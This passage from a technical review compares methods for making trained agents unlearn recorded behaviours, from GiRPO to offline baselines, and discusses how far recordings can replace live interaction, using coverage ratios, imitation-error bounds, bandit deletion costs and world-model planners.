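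### Inserting the forbidden rollout

Shi and Wang's method, GiRPO (group-injected relative policy optimization), adds the forbidden rollout to the group as if the agent had just produced it. For each target task, the program

1. samples a group of new rollouts from the current policy and discards any that repeat the forbidden one exactly;
2. inserts the forbidden rollout with a reward lower than the worst of the new ones, r_f = min(rᵢ) − δ;
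3. computes μ and σ from the new rollouts only;
4. gives the forbidden rollout the advantage A_f = max((r_f − μ)/σ, −λ), so that the penalty can never exceed λ.

The agent also practises all the other tasks with ordinary GRPO, and an extra term keeps it close to the original policy there.

Shi and Wang illustrate the last two steps with a group in which four new rollouts each earn 10 and the forbidden one gets 9.9. If the program included all five rewards in the statistics, the mean would be 9.98 and the standard deviation 0.04:

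| Treatment | Advantage of each new rollout | Advantage of the forbidden rollout |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the forbidden rollout | 0 | none |
| All five rewards in the statistics | (10 − 9.98)/0.04 = +0.5 | (9.9 − 9.98)/0.04 = −2.0 |
| GiRPO with λ = 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

In the middle row, training would reinforce four rollouts merely because they are not the forbidden one. A smaller δ wouldn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. Whenever the four new rewards are equal, their advantages are +0.5 and the forbidden rollout's is −2.0 for any δ. Leaving the forbidden reward out of the statistics solves this but makes σ zero. The forbidden rollout's advantage would then be −0.1 divided by almost zero, but the cap keeps it at −0.1.

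### The methods that train on the recording

Gradient ascent on the forbidden rollouts is the simplest rival method. Shi and Wang combine it with imitation of rollouts from the other tasks.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the original policy as the baseline. Shi and Wang use the forbidden rollouts as the rejected responses and take the preferred ones from alternative rollouts they sampled for the same tasks.

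Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected half. Its loss on a forbidden response y is

−log sigmoid(−a · log(π(y)/π₀(y)))

where π₀ is the original policy and a is a constant. Unlike gradient ascent, NPO pushes less and less as the response becomes unlikely. With a = 1, the push is 0.5 at the start and about 0.09 once the response is a tenth as likely as before. NPO also imitates rollouts from the other tasks.

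All three methods cut each rollout into steps. A training example consists of everything the agent has seen and done so far, followed by its next response.

Two further baselines use fresh rollouts, but only on tasks with nothing to unlearn. The first is GRPO alone. The second, NPO+GRPO, adds the NPO and GRPO losses, so the agent learns from recordings of the target tasks and from fresh rollouts on the other tasks.

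### Results in the household and the shop

In the main household test, the target tasks are all 650 "Clean" tasks, in which the agent must clean an object and put it somewhere. The remaining 2,903 tasks belong to five other types.

| Method | Live practice during the edit | Success on Clean | Exact repetition | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 91.5% | 33.9% | 87.3% |
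| Gradient ascent | None | 0.9% | 0.2% | 76.6% |
| NPO | None | 1.2% | 0.5% | 85.6% |
| DPO | None | 83.9% | 19.9% | 82.0% |
| GRPO | Other tasks | 92.2% | 23.4% | 90.6% |
| NPO+GRPO | Other tasks | 82.5% | 12.2% | 89.0% |
| GiRPO | All tasks | 88.4% | 1.4% | 88.5% |

GiRPO is the only method that nearly eliminates repetition without destroying the agent's ability to clean objects. The pattern is similar for heating and cooling tasks, where GiRPO leaves repetition at 3.7% and 3.6%, respectively.

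Plain GRPO reduced exact repetition by 10.5 percentage points, although it was given no information about what to forget. Shi and Wang take its results as confirmation that ordinary policy optimization does not itself cause forgetting. The similarity rating, which stayed at 83.0%, supports this, but the drop in exact repetition does not. Any further training changes some of an agent's behaviour, which is enough to break some exact matches.

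In a second household test, Shi and Wang drew 100 target tasks at random from all six types. They also tested a larger model in WebShop, with 100 target tasks out of 1,000.

| Method | Mixed household: success | Repetition | Other tasks | WebShop: success | Repetition | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 82.0% | 19.0% | 88.2% | 68.1% | 19.4% | 63.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 83.0% | 17.0% | 86.9% | 54.5% | 6.2% | 48.8% |
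| NPO | 75.1% | 3.8% | 77.0% | 58.7% | 16.9% | 55.3% |
| DPO | 75.3% | 9.2% | 81.5% | 62.8% | 15.5% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 85.3% | 12.0% | 88.5% | 62.4% | 15.5% | 67.3% |
| NPO+GRPO | 85.9% | 11.5% | 86.8% | 63.1% | 14.2% | 65.7% |
| GiRPO | 87.0% | 6.7% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 3.9% | 66.6% |

GiRPO's lead is smaller on the mixed tasks. NPO produced more forgetting there, but success fell by 7 points on the target tasks and 11 on the others. Repetition fell by 7.0 points with plain GRPO and 12.3 with GiRPO, so more than half of GiRPO's effect may be ordinary drift.

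Successful rollouts were also harder to unlearn than failed ones. Of the 650 recorded Clean rollouts, 595 had completed the task and 55 had not. After GiRPO, the agent never repeated any of the 55 in five attempts each, but it still repeated an average of 9 of the 595. Shi and Wang conclude that this is because the policy has learned the successful rollouts well. The reward probably contributes too. A new attempt that follows a successful forbidden rollout but opens one extra drawer counts as a different rollout and earns the full 10, so training reinforces close variants of successful rollouts but not of failed ones.

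This would be a serious limitation for the delivery company. GiRPO would penalise the recorded cycle-lane trips, but any new one would still earn a higher return than a trip on the pavement.

### Did interaction make the difference?

In the first table, GiRPO has the most practice and the best results. It also differs from the other methods in ways besides practice, so the table doesn't establish that live interaction explains its results.

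In the worked example, when all four new rollouts succeed, their advantages are zero and the forbidden rollout's advantage is at the cap. The new rollouts then have no effect on the direction of the update, so a program could compute that direction from the recording alone. Such groups must have been common. If the program samples eight rollouts per task and each has a 91.5% chance of success, all eight succeed about 49% of the time, and more often if some tasks are easier than others. Shi and Wang also report that, of the different caps, setting δ and λ both to 1 gave the forbidden rollouts an average advantage of −0.995. The penalty was therefore practically constant whatever the agent did in its new attempts.

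The forgetting part of GiRPO is therefore close to a weak form of gradient ascent. At the start of each batch, it pushes the policy in essentially the same direction as gradient ascent, away from the recorded actions. The push is much gentler, and it stops for the rest of the batch once an action is somewhat less likely. None of this requires access to an environment.

Shi and Wang attribute part of the baselines' failure to splitting rollouts into steps, which they say ignores the dependencies between actions. This is doubtful for gradient ascent. The log-probability of a sequence of actions is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, and each training example contains the full history, so training on separate steps changes the model in much the same direction as training on the whole rollout. Splitting could matter a lot for NPO. If each step of a ten-step rollout becomes half as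 likely, the whole rollout becomes about a thousand times less likely. An NPO loss on the whole rollout would almost stop changing the model at that point, but the step-by-step version continues until every step is rare, including harmless ones such as walking to the sink. Applying NPO to whole recorded rollouts would test this without any new interaction.

The baselines' retain data also differ between the tests. When all the Clean tasks are targets, the imitation term for gradient ascent and NPO contains no examples of cleaning, and success falls to about 1%. In the mixed test, the retain data include many similar tasks, and success does not collapse. The content of the recordings therefore had a large effect, even though neither method used live practice.

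Other results show that interaction isn't sufficient. NPO+GRPO uses live interaction and still repeats 12.2% of the Clean rollouts. However, its live training excludes the target tasks, so it includes no new attempts at cleaning. In an appendix, Shi and Wang report results for on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the agent's own responses on the target tasks. They combined this with GRPO on the other tasks. Success on Clean was 81.1% and repetition was 15.1%. They describe this as a basic version that probably needs adapting.

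The appendix also includes the closest thing to an offline rival to GiRPO. Shi and Wang sampled alternative rollouts for the Clean tasks and trained NPO on both these and the forbidden ones. Success rose from 1.2% to 87.85%, almost the same as with GiRPO, and repetition was 12.0%. So a fixed set of alternatives was enough to restore the agent's ability to clean. But success fell by 20 points on tasks that involve cooling an object and by 10 points on tasks with two objects. This version used the alternatives in place of imitation data from other tasks, and the obvious next step would be to use both. A developer would also need a log with several different attempts at each task, since the forbidden rollout alone offers no alternatives.

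Live practice on the target tasks probably helped in the shop, where success rose by 8.1 points with GiRPO and fell by 5.7 with plain GRPO, which practised only on other purchases. The gain is partly a training effect, because GiRPO earns rewards on the same tasks that Shi and Wang use to measure success. It is useful to a developer who wants those tasks to keep working, but it is little evidence of whether forgetting requires an environment.

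### An experiment that would isolate access

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes GiRPO with stored comparison rollouts. To find out what access contributes, researchers would have to keep the loss, the cap, the tasks and the forbidden rollouts the same, and vary only the source of the other rollouts:

| Version | Where the comparison rollouts come from | Environment during the edit |
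|---|---|---|
| Live | The current policy, before every update | Always open |
| Refreshed | The current policy, at a few fixed points | Open occasionally |
| Stored | The original policy, sampled once in advance | Closed |
| Log | Whatever the agent's training happened to record | Closed |

The stored versions would also need recordings for the other tasks, because otherwise GRPO would still train on live rollouts for those. They should contain as many different rollouts as the live version uses in total, or the experiment couldn't separate the effect of freshness from that of quantity. Each version needs a separately tuned learning rate and a final test in the simulator. If the stored version matched GiRPO's 88.4% success and 1.4% repetition, live access would have added nothing beyond what a good archive could supply. If it reduced repetition as much but completed fewer tasks, fresh rollouts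 would matter mainly for finding new ways to complete them.

Such a design could follow research on other tasks. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the same DPO loss throughout and varies only how often the model generating the responses gets the latest weights, from never to after every update.

Some evidence suggests that stored rollouts would work with GRPO. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, divided training into a few large stages, for example four, and generated all the rollouts for a stage before training on them. Five language models trained this way did at least as well on mathematics problems as with standard GRPO, and training took about half the time. They had to relax the usual limits on each update, and to drop parts of the responses with negative advantages because those parts made training unstable. Unlearning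 could have the same problem, because the forbidden rollout always has a negative advantage.

In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused old rollouts during unlearning. They trained language models with GRPO to refuse questions about the material to be forgotten and to answer everything else. Their method, ReRULE, saves groups of responses that earned low rewards early in training and mixes them with fresh ones later. When a model had to forget the Harry Potter books, a score for retained knowledge rose from 46.3 without the saved responses to 56.2 with them. Saving groups at random removed most of the benefit. Old rollouts can therefore help if they are well chosen, although ReRULE also keeps generating new ones throughout training.

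### Does on-policy training preserve other skills?

Live interaction may also cause fewer side effects. Several studies have found that language models lose fewer of their existing skills when they train on their own current outputs than when they imitate a fixed dataset. These studies are about learning something new, but unlearning also has to change one behaviour without damaging the rest.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (training on given answers) on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They also trained the robot policy OpenVLA to pick up a can in a simulator and then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO preserved the old skills much better.

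To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained on the model's own current answers and two on fixed answers. In each pair, one method learned from both wrong and correct answers, and the other only from correct ones. Both methods that used current answers preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, and including wrong answers made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far the policy moves during training. A policy that learns from its own outputs tends to find a solution close to where it started. They measure the distance between the old and new policies on the new task with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

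Their results also show that training on a fixed dataset can work as well as training on fresh rollouts. A model trained to imitate a GRPO-trained model's outputs preserved as much as the GRPO-trained model had. In the image experiment, imitating the correct answers closest to the original model's own preserved even more than reinforcement learning did. The outcome depended on which answers the dataset contained, not on whether the model had produced them during training. This is hard for a developer to apply, because the best answers to imitate come from a model that has already solved the problem.

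In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. On an arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases.

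They also tested how fresh the data need to be. Imitating correct answers that the original model had generated once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to sample a large archive just before the environment closes, because the whole archive would come from the original policy.

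Later studies make the advantage look less general. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in a row. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3% straight after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell about twice as far, from 62.8% to 40.3%. When they added a penalty for changing the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, the fall with GRPO shrank to about 2 points, without any stored data from those tasks.

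Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, present the strongest challenge, because they separated factors that earlier studies had changed together. They trained a small model to match a larger teacher's word probabilities, on either its own responses or the teacher's, and varied the loss and the learning rate independently. At the lower learning rate, performance on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model wrote the responses. At the higher rate, it dropped by 11 to 14 points. Training on its own responses helped the small model with harder versions of the arithmetic game but didn't consistently protect its other skills.

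This partly contradicts Chen and colleagues, who found that a low learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but also left the model worse at the new task. The teacher may explain the difference. It supplies a probability for every possible next word, far more information than a single correct answer, so small updates may be enough. This implies that some of the damage under gradient ascent, NPO or DPO in Shi and Wang's comparison could come from the size of the updates. Their reported sweeps for gradient ascent and NPO vary the weight on the retain data instead.

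Side effects also depend on more than how much the model changes. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had drifted almost equally far from the original, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance while the other, which had learned from a teacher's corrections to its own responses, retained 95%. Training on current outputs seems useful for limiting side effects, but a careful choice of learning rate, loss and data can sometimes achieve the same result offline.

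### A live environment, or only fresh samples?

In nearly all the experiments, the model gives a single answer. Fresh samples of that kind require no environment, so most of this evidence doesn't concern live interaction.

*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses such samples to unlearn facts. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and gets an extra instruction not to reveal the forgotten information. The model being edited generates its own answers without this instruction, and training moves its probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. On other questions, the teacher works without the instruction, which keeps the model's behaviour steady. The method needs no reward or environment. After training on questions about invented authors, a model reproduced almost none of the answers to be forgotten, and its general score stayed slightly above the original's.

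But fresh samples alone didn't preserve the other skills. When Pang and colleagues left out the training on everything else, the general score of one of their two models fell from 0.64 to 0.02, even though the model was still learning from its own answers.

An agent that acts over several steps also needs new observations from its environment. Training OpenVLA on the can task therefore required a simulator, as did GiRPO's training in the household and shop environments.

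*UI-S1* (2025) describes an intermediate method for agents that operate apps through the screen. The agent works through a recorded task, choosing its own action at each step and keeping its earlier outputs in its history. When its choice differs from the recorded one, a separate module patches the difference so that the episode can continue along the recording. Training then accounts for how later steps turn out, as it would with live interaction. A developer could use the same approach during unlearning to see what an edited agent would choose at every recorded screen. But the next screen always comes from the recording, so the agent never has to respond to the page that its own different choice would have opened.

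## Coverage: situations the recordings do not contain

Unlearning is meant to change how an agent acts, which also changes the situations it encounters. The recordings cover the situations that the old policy and its teachers encountered. Once the delivery robot loses its cycle-lane habit, it will drive along stretches of pavement that few recorded trips include, among bins and café tables it has hardly seen. An offline method can learn about those stretches only from what the recordings contain.

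### The coverage ratio

Researchers measure this gap with the coverage ratio that TrajDeleter's convergence theorem assumes to be finite. It compares ν(s), how often the changed policy would visit a state, with μ(s), how often the state occurs in the recordings:

C = the largest value of ν(s) / μ(s) over all states s

C is 1 if the two frequencies match in every state, and infinite if the changed policy reaches any state the recordings don't contain. A developer without an environment usually can't calculate C, because ν depends on how the environment responds to the changed policy.

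Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building by one of two corridors. Of 1,000 recorded deliveries, 980 went through corridor A and 20 through corridor B, and 12 of the 20 succeeded. The company then makes the robot unlearn its use of A, so every delivery goes through B. The new frequency of B is 1 and the recorded frequency is 0.02, so C is 50.

From the recordings, the company would estimate a success rate of 60% in B. With only 20 trips, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the robot might fail anywhere from about one delivery in five to three in five. Four hundred live trials in B would narrow the interval to about 5 points either way. Under the old policy, only one delivery in fifty went through B, so the company would need about 20,000 deliveries to record 400 trips there. One live trial in B therefore replaces C recorded deliveries. If the robot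 had never used B, no number of recordings would give an estimate.

The interval also assumes that the 20 trips are typical. If the old robot used B only at night, when nobody was there, more recordings of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong number. On the other hand, C treats the two corridors as unrelated. The 980 trips through A contain a lot of information about doors, wheels and people stepping aside, and a network may apply some of it to B.

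### Estimating value without data

In the equation Q(s,a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)], the recording supplies r and s′, but the changed policy chooses a′. If the recording doesn't include that action in that state, the network has to estimate its value from other situations. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

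Suppose the robot reaches a junction where the best available route is worth 2, but the network estimates a value of 8 for cutting through a storeroom that no recorded trip entered. A policy that chooses actions with high estimated values will pick the storeroom. The next update then uses 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 as the target for the step that led to the junction, so one bad estimate can spread backwards through accurately recorded steps. A live robot would try the storeroom, find it locked and lower its estimate, but offline training provides no such correction.

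Fujimoto and colleagues showed this on Hopper, the one-legged robot from the TrajDeleter tests. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on identical data, but only one agent chose the actions in that data. The agent that didn't choose them did much worse in every trial. Neither a million steps of deliberately varied data nor an expert's recordings prevented the problem. The agent trained on the expert's recordings soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others whose value it overestimated.

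In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) describe an experiment that is closer to unlearning because it starts from a competent agent. They trained agents on Atari games, then split each agent into two identical copies. One copy stopped learning and kept playing, while the other trained on recordings of that play. C was 1 at the split, but the second copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games, including some where it had started out near-optimal. The frozen copy seldom took bad actions, so the recordings contained too little about them, and the second copy came to overrate some of them.

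So good coverage of states isn't enough if the recorded actions hardly vary. The decline also occurred when the learner fitted the recorded returns instead of its own estimates. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the Q equation amplifies the error but does not cause it.

The danger may be smaller for unlearning. TrajDeleter takes 10,000 training steps, while a full Atari run covers 200 million steps of play, so the edit may end before much damage occurs. Ostrovski and colleagues also found that the learner kept up with the active agent when only its last layer was trained on the recordings, which favours edits that change few weights. The problem can still affect TrajDeleter, because it refits Q using the actions the changed policy would take next.

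### Small errors over a long episode

A cloned policy has no value function, but its mistakes can still take it into unfamiliar situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose that a policy disagrees with its demonstrator at a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over an episode of T steps,

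J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The square appears because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The policy makes about Tε first mistakes per episode, and each leaves half the episode still to go on average, which gives T²ε/2. The bound is twice that. For an episode of 150 steps, as in Pathak and Krishna's simulation, and one error per thousand steps, it allows 22.5 units of extra cost. For an episode twice as long it allows 90.

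Ross and colleagues reduce this growth with a method called DAgger. The robot drives under its own policy, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for every state it reaches, and the program retrains the policy on all the data so far. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now measured on states that the robot itself visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong turn adds at most 5, the bound for the 150-step episode is 0.75 plus a constant. If a wrong turn can send the robot down a staircase, u may be close to T, which would make the guarantee no better than before.

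*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the error of cloning with the usual log-probability loss can grow linearly with the length of the episode rather than quadratically. This holds when the demonstrator is deterministic and a single network, used for all time steps, can represent it exactly. Under these conditions, interactive imitation can't improve on linear growth without further assumptions. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the episode's length, longer episodes did not make the cloned policies worse. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for example through exploration.

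The theory is much less favourable for continuous actions, such as steering angles. A network can match "turn left" exactly, but it can only approximate an angle of 13.2 degrees. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in operation can exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning.

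This is a worst case, though, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways around it. Cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. In their simulations, policies did better when they committed to several movements at once or, like π0.5, refined random numbers into movements. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that only observes demonstrations avoids exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two of these remedies, committing to several actions at once and exploring while collecting data. A developer would have to explore before the environment closes.

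All these guarantees compare a policy with the demonstrator whose recordings it learned from. That comparison is reasonable for deletion, because a robot retrained on the retain set imitates the remaining operators. It is less suitable for repair, because the company wants a robot that always stays on the pavement, and perhaps no operator ever did so for a whole trip.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) investigated where offline policies go wrong. They trained policies from recordings on six simulated tasks and then let them continue learning live. Throughout, they measured how far each policy's actions were from those of a near-optimal policy, both in recorded states and in states the policy itself reached. On many of the tasks, live practice reduced the error only in the states the policy reached, while the error in recorded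 states hardly changed. The policies had apparently already learned most of what they could about the recorded situations. A developer who tests an edited robot on held-out recordings measures the error in recorded states, which was already low.

Park and colleagues also compared expert recordings that had different amounts of random noise in the actions. Noisier recordings generally produced better policies, because they covered more states. If the delivery company had thrown out the trips where operators wandered to tidy its archive, it would have lost some of its best material for unlearning.

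### A problem where recordings are exponentially worse

More data or a better algorithm can't always make up for the lack of live interaction. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves this for a class of problems in which the offline learner has almost every advantage. The value of every action under the best policy is guaranteed to be a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. For every state and action in the dataset, it gets the exact reward and the exact probabilities of the next state, as if it had seen infinitely many repeats. Whoever selects the data can choose the best possible set for the whole class of problems, but must do so before seeing any results. Episodes have no fixed length, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ.

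Even so, the number of state–action pairs the learner needs grows exponentially with d, where d + 1 is the number of features. Zanette summarises the growth as roughly (1/(1−γ))ᵈ. The exact expression is smaller, but for γ = 0.99 and d = 20 it still exceeds 70 billion. An interactive learner solves the same problem by trying 21 policies for one step each.

In Zanette's construction, one action gives a known reward of ½. The others give no reward, except possibly those in one tiny region whose location varies from problem to problem. A learner whose data miss the region can't tell whether it contains a reward. The region could be in exponentially many places, so a fixed dataset of any practical size will miss some of them. But what happens after each action also depends on where the region is, so an interactive learner can use its first few trials to work out the location and then check whether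 it contains a reward.

Zanette designed this problem to be hard, and office corridors are unlikely to resemble it. The difficulty disappears if episodes have a fixed length and feedback is still exact. An agent being edited also starts from a trained policy, which the learner in the proof doesn't have. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a large enough archive can replace interaction, but it doesn't estimate the loss on an ordinary task.

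### What deletion costs when coverage is uneven

Deletion makes coverage worse because it removes recordings. In *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for the simplest kind of decision problem. (This is a different group from the one that proposed decremental learning.) In a multi-armed bandit, the agent chooses among m actions, called arms, and each gives a random reward between 0 and 1. There are no states, and one choice has no effect on the next. The learner has to pick the best arm from a dataset of N records, each listing an arm and its reward. On average, at least 1/C\* of the records are of the best arm, so a policy that always picks that arm has a coverage ratio of at most C\*. If corridor B is the better one, C\* is 50.

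The learner uses a pessimistic rule. It gives each arm a the score

average reward − √( ln(m/τ) / (2N(a)) )

and picks the highest. N(a) is the number of records for that arm, and τ is a small number that sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose deliveries through corridor A succeed half the time. With τ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.06 for A and 0.44 for B. Corridor A then scores 0.44 and B only 0.16, so the rule picks A although B has the higher average.

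Now someone asks the company to delete k records of one arm. In the rollback method, the program subtracts them from the stored average and count, which gives the same result as retraining. In the noise method, it keeps the old score and adds enough random noise to hide whether the records were ever there. Ye, Wang and colleagues bound the average reward lost by picking a worse arm, up to a constant factor:

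rollback: √( C\* ln(Nm) / max{1, N − 2kC\*} )

noise: √( C\* ln(Nm) / N ) + kgC\*/N

The number g grows as the tolerances ε and δ in the definition of approximate unlearning get stricter. The company gets whichever bound is smaller.

Each deleted record counts as 2C\* records in the rollback bound. Suppose the company has recorded 10,000 deliveries, 200 of them through B, and has to delete 50 of those 200. Then 2kC\* is 5,000, and the guarantee is about as weak as if the company had started with half its archive. After 100 deletions, N − 2kC\* reaches zero and the rollback guarantee is useless.

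The real cost is probably lower. With 150 records of B instead of 200, the statistical error in B's average grows by about 15%, while the bound grows by 41%. The difference seems to arise because the bound allows for the archive to contain only half the expected number of trips through B. Ye, Wang and colleagues also prove that, when C\* is at least 2, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of

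e^(−ε) · √( C\* / (N − k) )

Here a deleted record counts as only one record, so the two results leave a wide range for how much a deletion harms performance. In both, poor coverage of the best arm harms performance whatever the method.

The effect of deletion also depends on which arm loses records. For datasets with a fixed number of records per arm, Ye, Wang and colleagues give a bound that depends on how many records remain on the affected arm. Deleting 50 records from corridor A leaves 9,750, which makes almost no difference, but deleting 50 from corridor B reduces its records from 200 to 150.

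Noise works better than rollback when the deleted records belong to the arm that currently looks best and the privacy requirement is loose. In tests on synthetic data with five arms, when the deletions came from the best arm, an algorithm that switches between the two lost 4–23% less reward than rollback alone on datasets of up to 1,300 records, and 35–77% less than noise alone on datasets of 2,200 or more.

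The theory assumes that the choice of records to delete does not depend on their rewards, but dissatisfied customers may be more likely to request deletion. If the customers behind four of the eight failures in B do so, the success rate in the remaining data rises from 60% to 75%, even though the corridor has not improved. Engineers who remove faulty episodes break the assumption on purpose. The theory also leaves out compounding error, because a bandit has no next state. Deletion therefore probably harms an agent's performance more than a bandit's.

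### Staying close to recorded behaviour

A policy can avoid situations where missing data make value estimates unreliable. In the BCQ algorithm, one network learns to generate actions like those in the recordings, and a second network adjusts them slightly. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues, who proposed BCQ, prove that in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions, a version of this rule does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that made the recordings.

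This constraint protects an agent well if it should keep doing roughly what it did, but it can prevent an agent from unlearning part of its behaviour. If the forget set helped train the network that generates actions, that network will keep generating actions that take the cycle lane. To avoid this, the company would have to build the constraint from the retain set alone. The constraint would then work well at corners where many retained trips took the pavement and poorly where almost none did.

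The pessimistic rule has the same drawback, since it sends the robot back through corridor A. The company could forbid A, but B's low score would then correctly reflect how little anyone knows about B. This caution makes the robot less likely to act on a wild guess, but it adds no information about the new route.

### A few supervised trials

A small amount of live data can help a great deal if it covers situations that the recordings cover poorly. Suppose the company sends its robot through B 80 times with someone walking behind, and the success rate is again about 60%. Combining these trips with the 20 recorded ones narrows the interval to about 10 points either way. The old policy would have needed about 4,000 deliveries to produce those 80 trips. Zanette's result also supports choosing each trial based on earlier ones, since this is how 21 policies can achieve what would otherwise take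 billions of records.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much of its own experience a passive learner needs. When 10–20% of the data in each training batch came from the learner's own play, its disadvantage shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. These percentages describe the mixture in each batch, not the total amount of new data. The learner played throughout training and stored its experience, so it may have collected as much data as the active agent did. The experiment supports mixing new data with old but does not show how few new episodes would be enough.

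Some methods improve a policy while it does its ordinary work. Park and colleagues keep the value function fixed and shift each action a little in the direction that raises its estimated value:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s,a)

where β sets the size of the shift. This needs no new rewards and no further training. A second version also updates the policy, using the states it meets in operation. Both improved performance on many of eight simulated tasks. After unlearning, the company would have to use the edited value function for this. The old one still rates the cycle lane highly and would steer the robot back towards it.

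Supervised trials are realistic for the office robot and the delivery robot on a quiet street, but hardly so for robots in the hospital or the private home, where the objections to live interaction apply even to a few trials.

### Learning a world model from the recordings

A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It is a learned version of P, so in principle a developer can train one from recordings and let the edited policy practise inside it. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives recent evidence of how well such a model works when a robot has to leave its usual path. Its method leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so it is not unlearning.

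They used π0.5 on ten simulated tabletop tasks and varied the starting positions until its success rate dropped to 72.6%. For each task, they recorded 200 rollouts and noted only whether each succeeded. They trained a value function on these rollouts to estimate how close the policy is to finishing the task, and trained the world model on the same rollouts and 53 minutes of human demonstrations from all ten tasks. When the estimate suggests the robot has stopped making progress, a planner tries many short sequences of actions in the world model. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then the original policy takes over again.

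Adding the planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5% over 3,000 trials. Crosby and colleagues ran each trial with and without the planner from the same start, so they could count how many outcomes changed. The planner turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. Some of the new failures came from errors in the world model. On a task with a thin wine bottle, the model predicted successful grasps that did not happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Because the planner searches for sequences that score well, it also tends to find those that score well only because the model is wrong.

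Other methods trained on recordings did much worse. Crosby and colleagues adapted LatentSafe, a method for keeping robots out of unsafe states, to step in when the robot stopped making progress. On the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack, it turned 7 failures into successes but 80 successes into failures, lowering the success rate from 53.0% to 28.7%. LatentSafe's fallback policy learns to stay among states from which the robot can still reach the goal, so it is of little use once the robot has left them.

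Two standard offline algorithms, which trained replacement policies from the rollouts, averaged 39.6% and 42.2% on four of the tasks, compared with 65.2% for the original policy. They did worse partly because they started without π0.5's earlier training. Crosby and colleagues also blame narrow coverage, since π0.5 acts almost the same way every time and the rollouts therefore contain few alternatives to learn from. The weaker algorithm also trained on transitions from the world model. It succeeded in only 7.3% of runs on a task where the robot has to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, and success there depends on predicting the drawer accurately. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to let an edited policy practise in a learned model.

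The planner did better when its recordings included things the policy did not normally do. On the task of opening a middle drawer, the original policy succeeded 66.7% of the time and the planner 93.7%. When Crosby and colleagues trained everything on the policy's own 200 rollouts, without the demonstrations, the planner succeeded 81.3% of the time, so nearly half the gain depended on the demonstrations.

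A developer with access to the weights can more simply train π0.5 further on its own successful rollouts. This raised the average on the four tasks to 78.2%, close to the planner's 80.9%. When a real arm had to open a lunchbox, the planner raised success from 40% to 60%, but only 50 runs used the planner.

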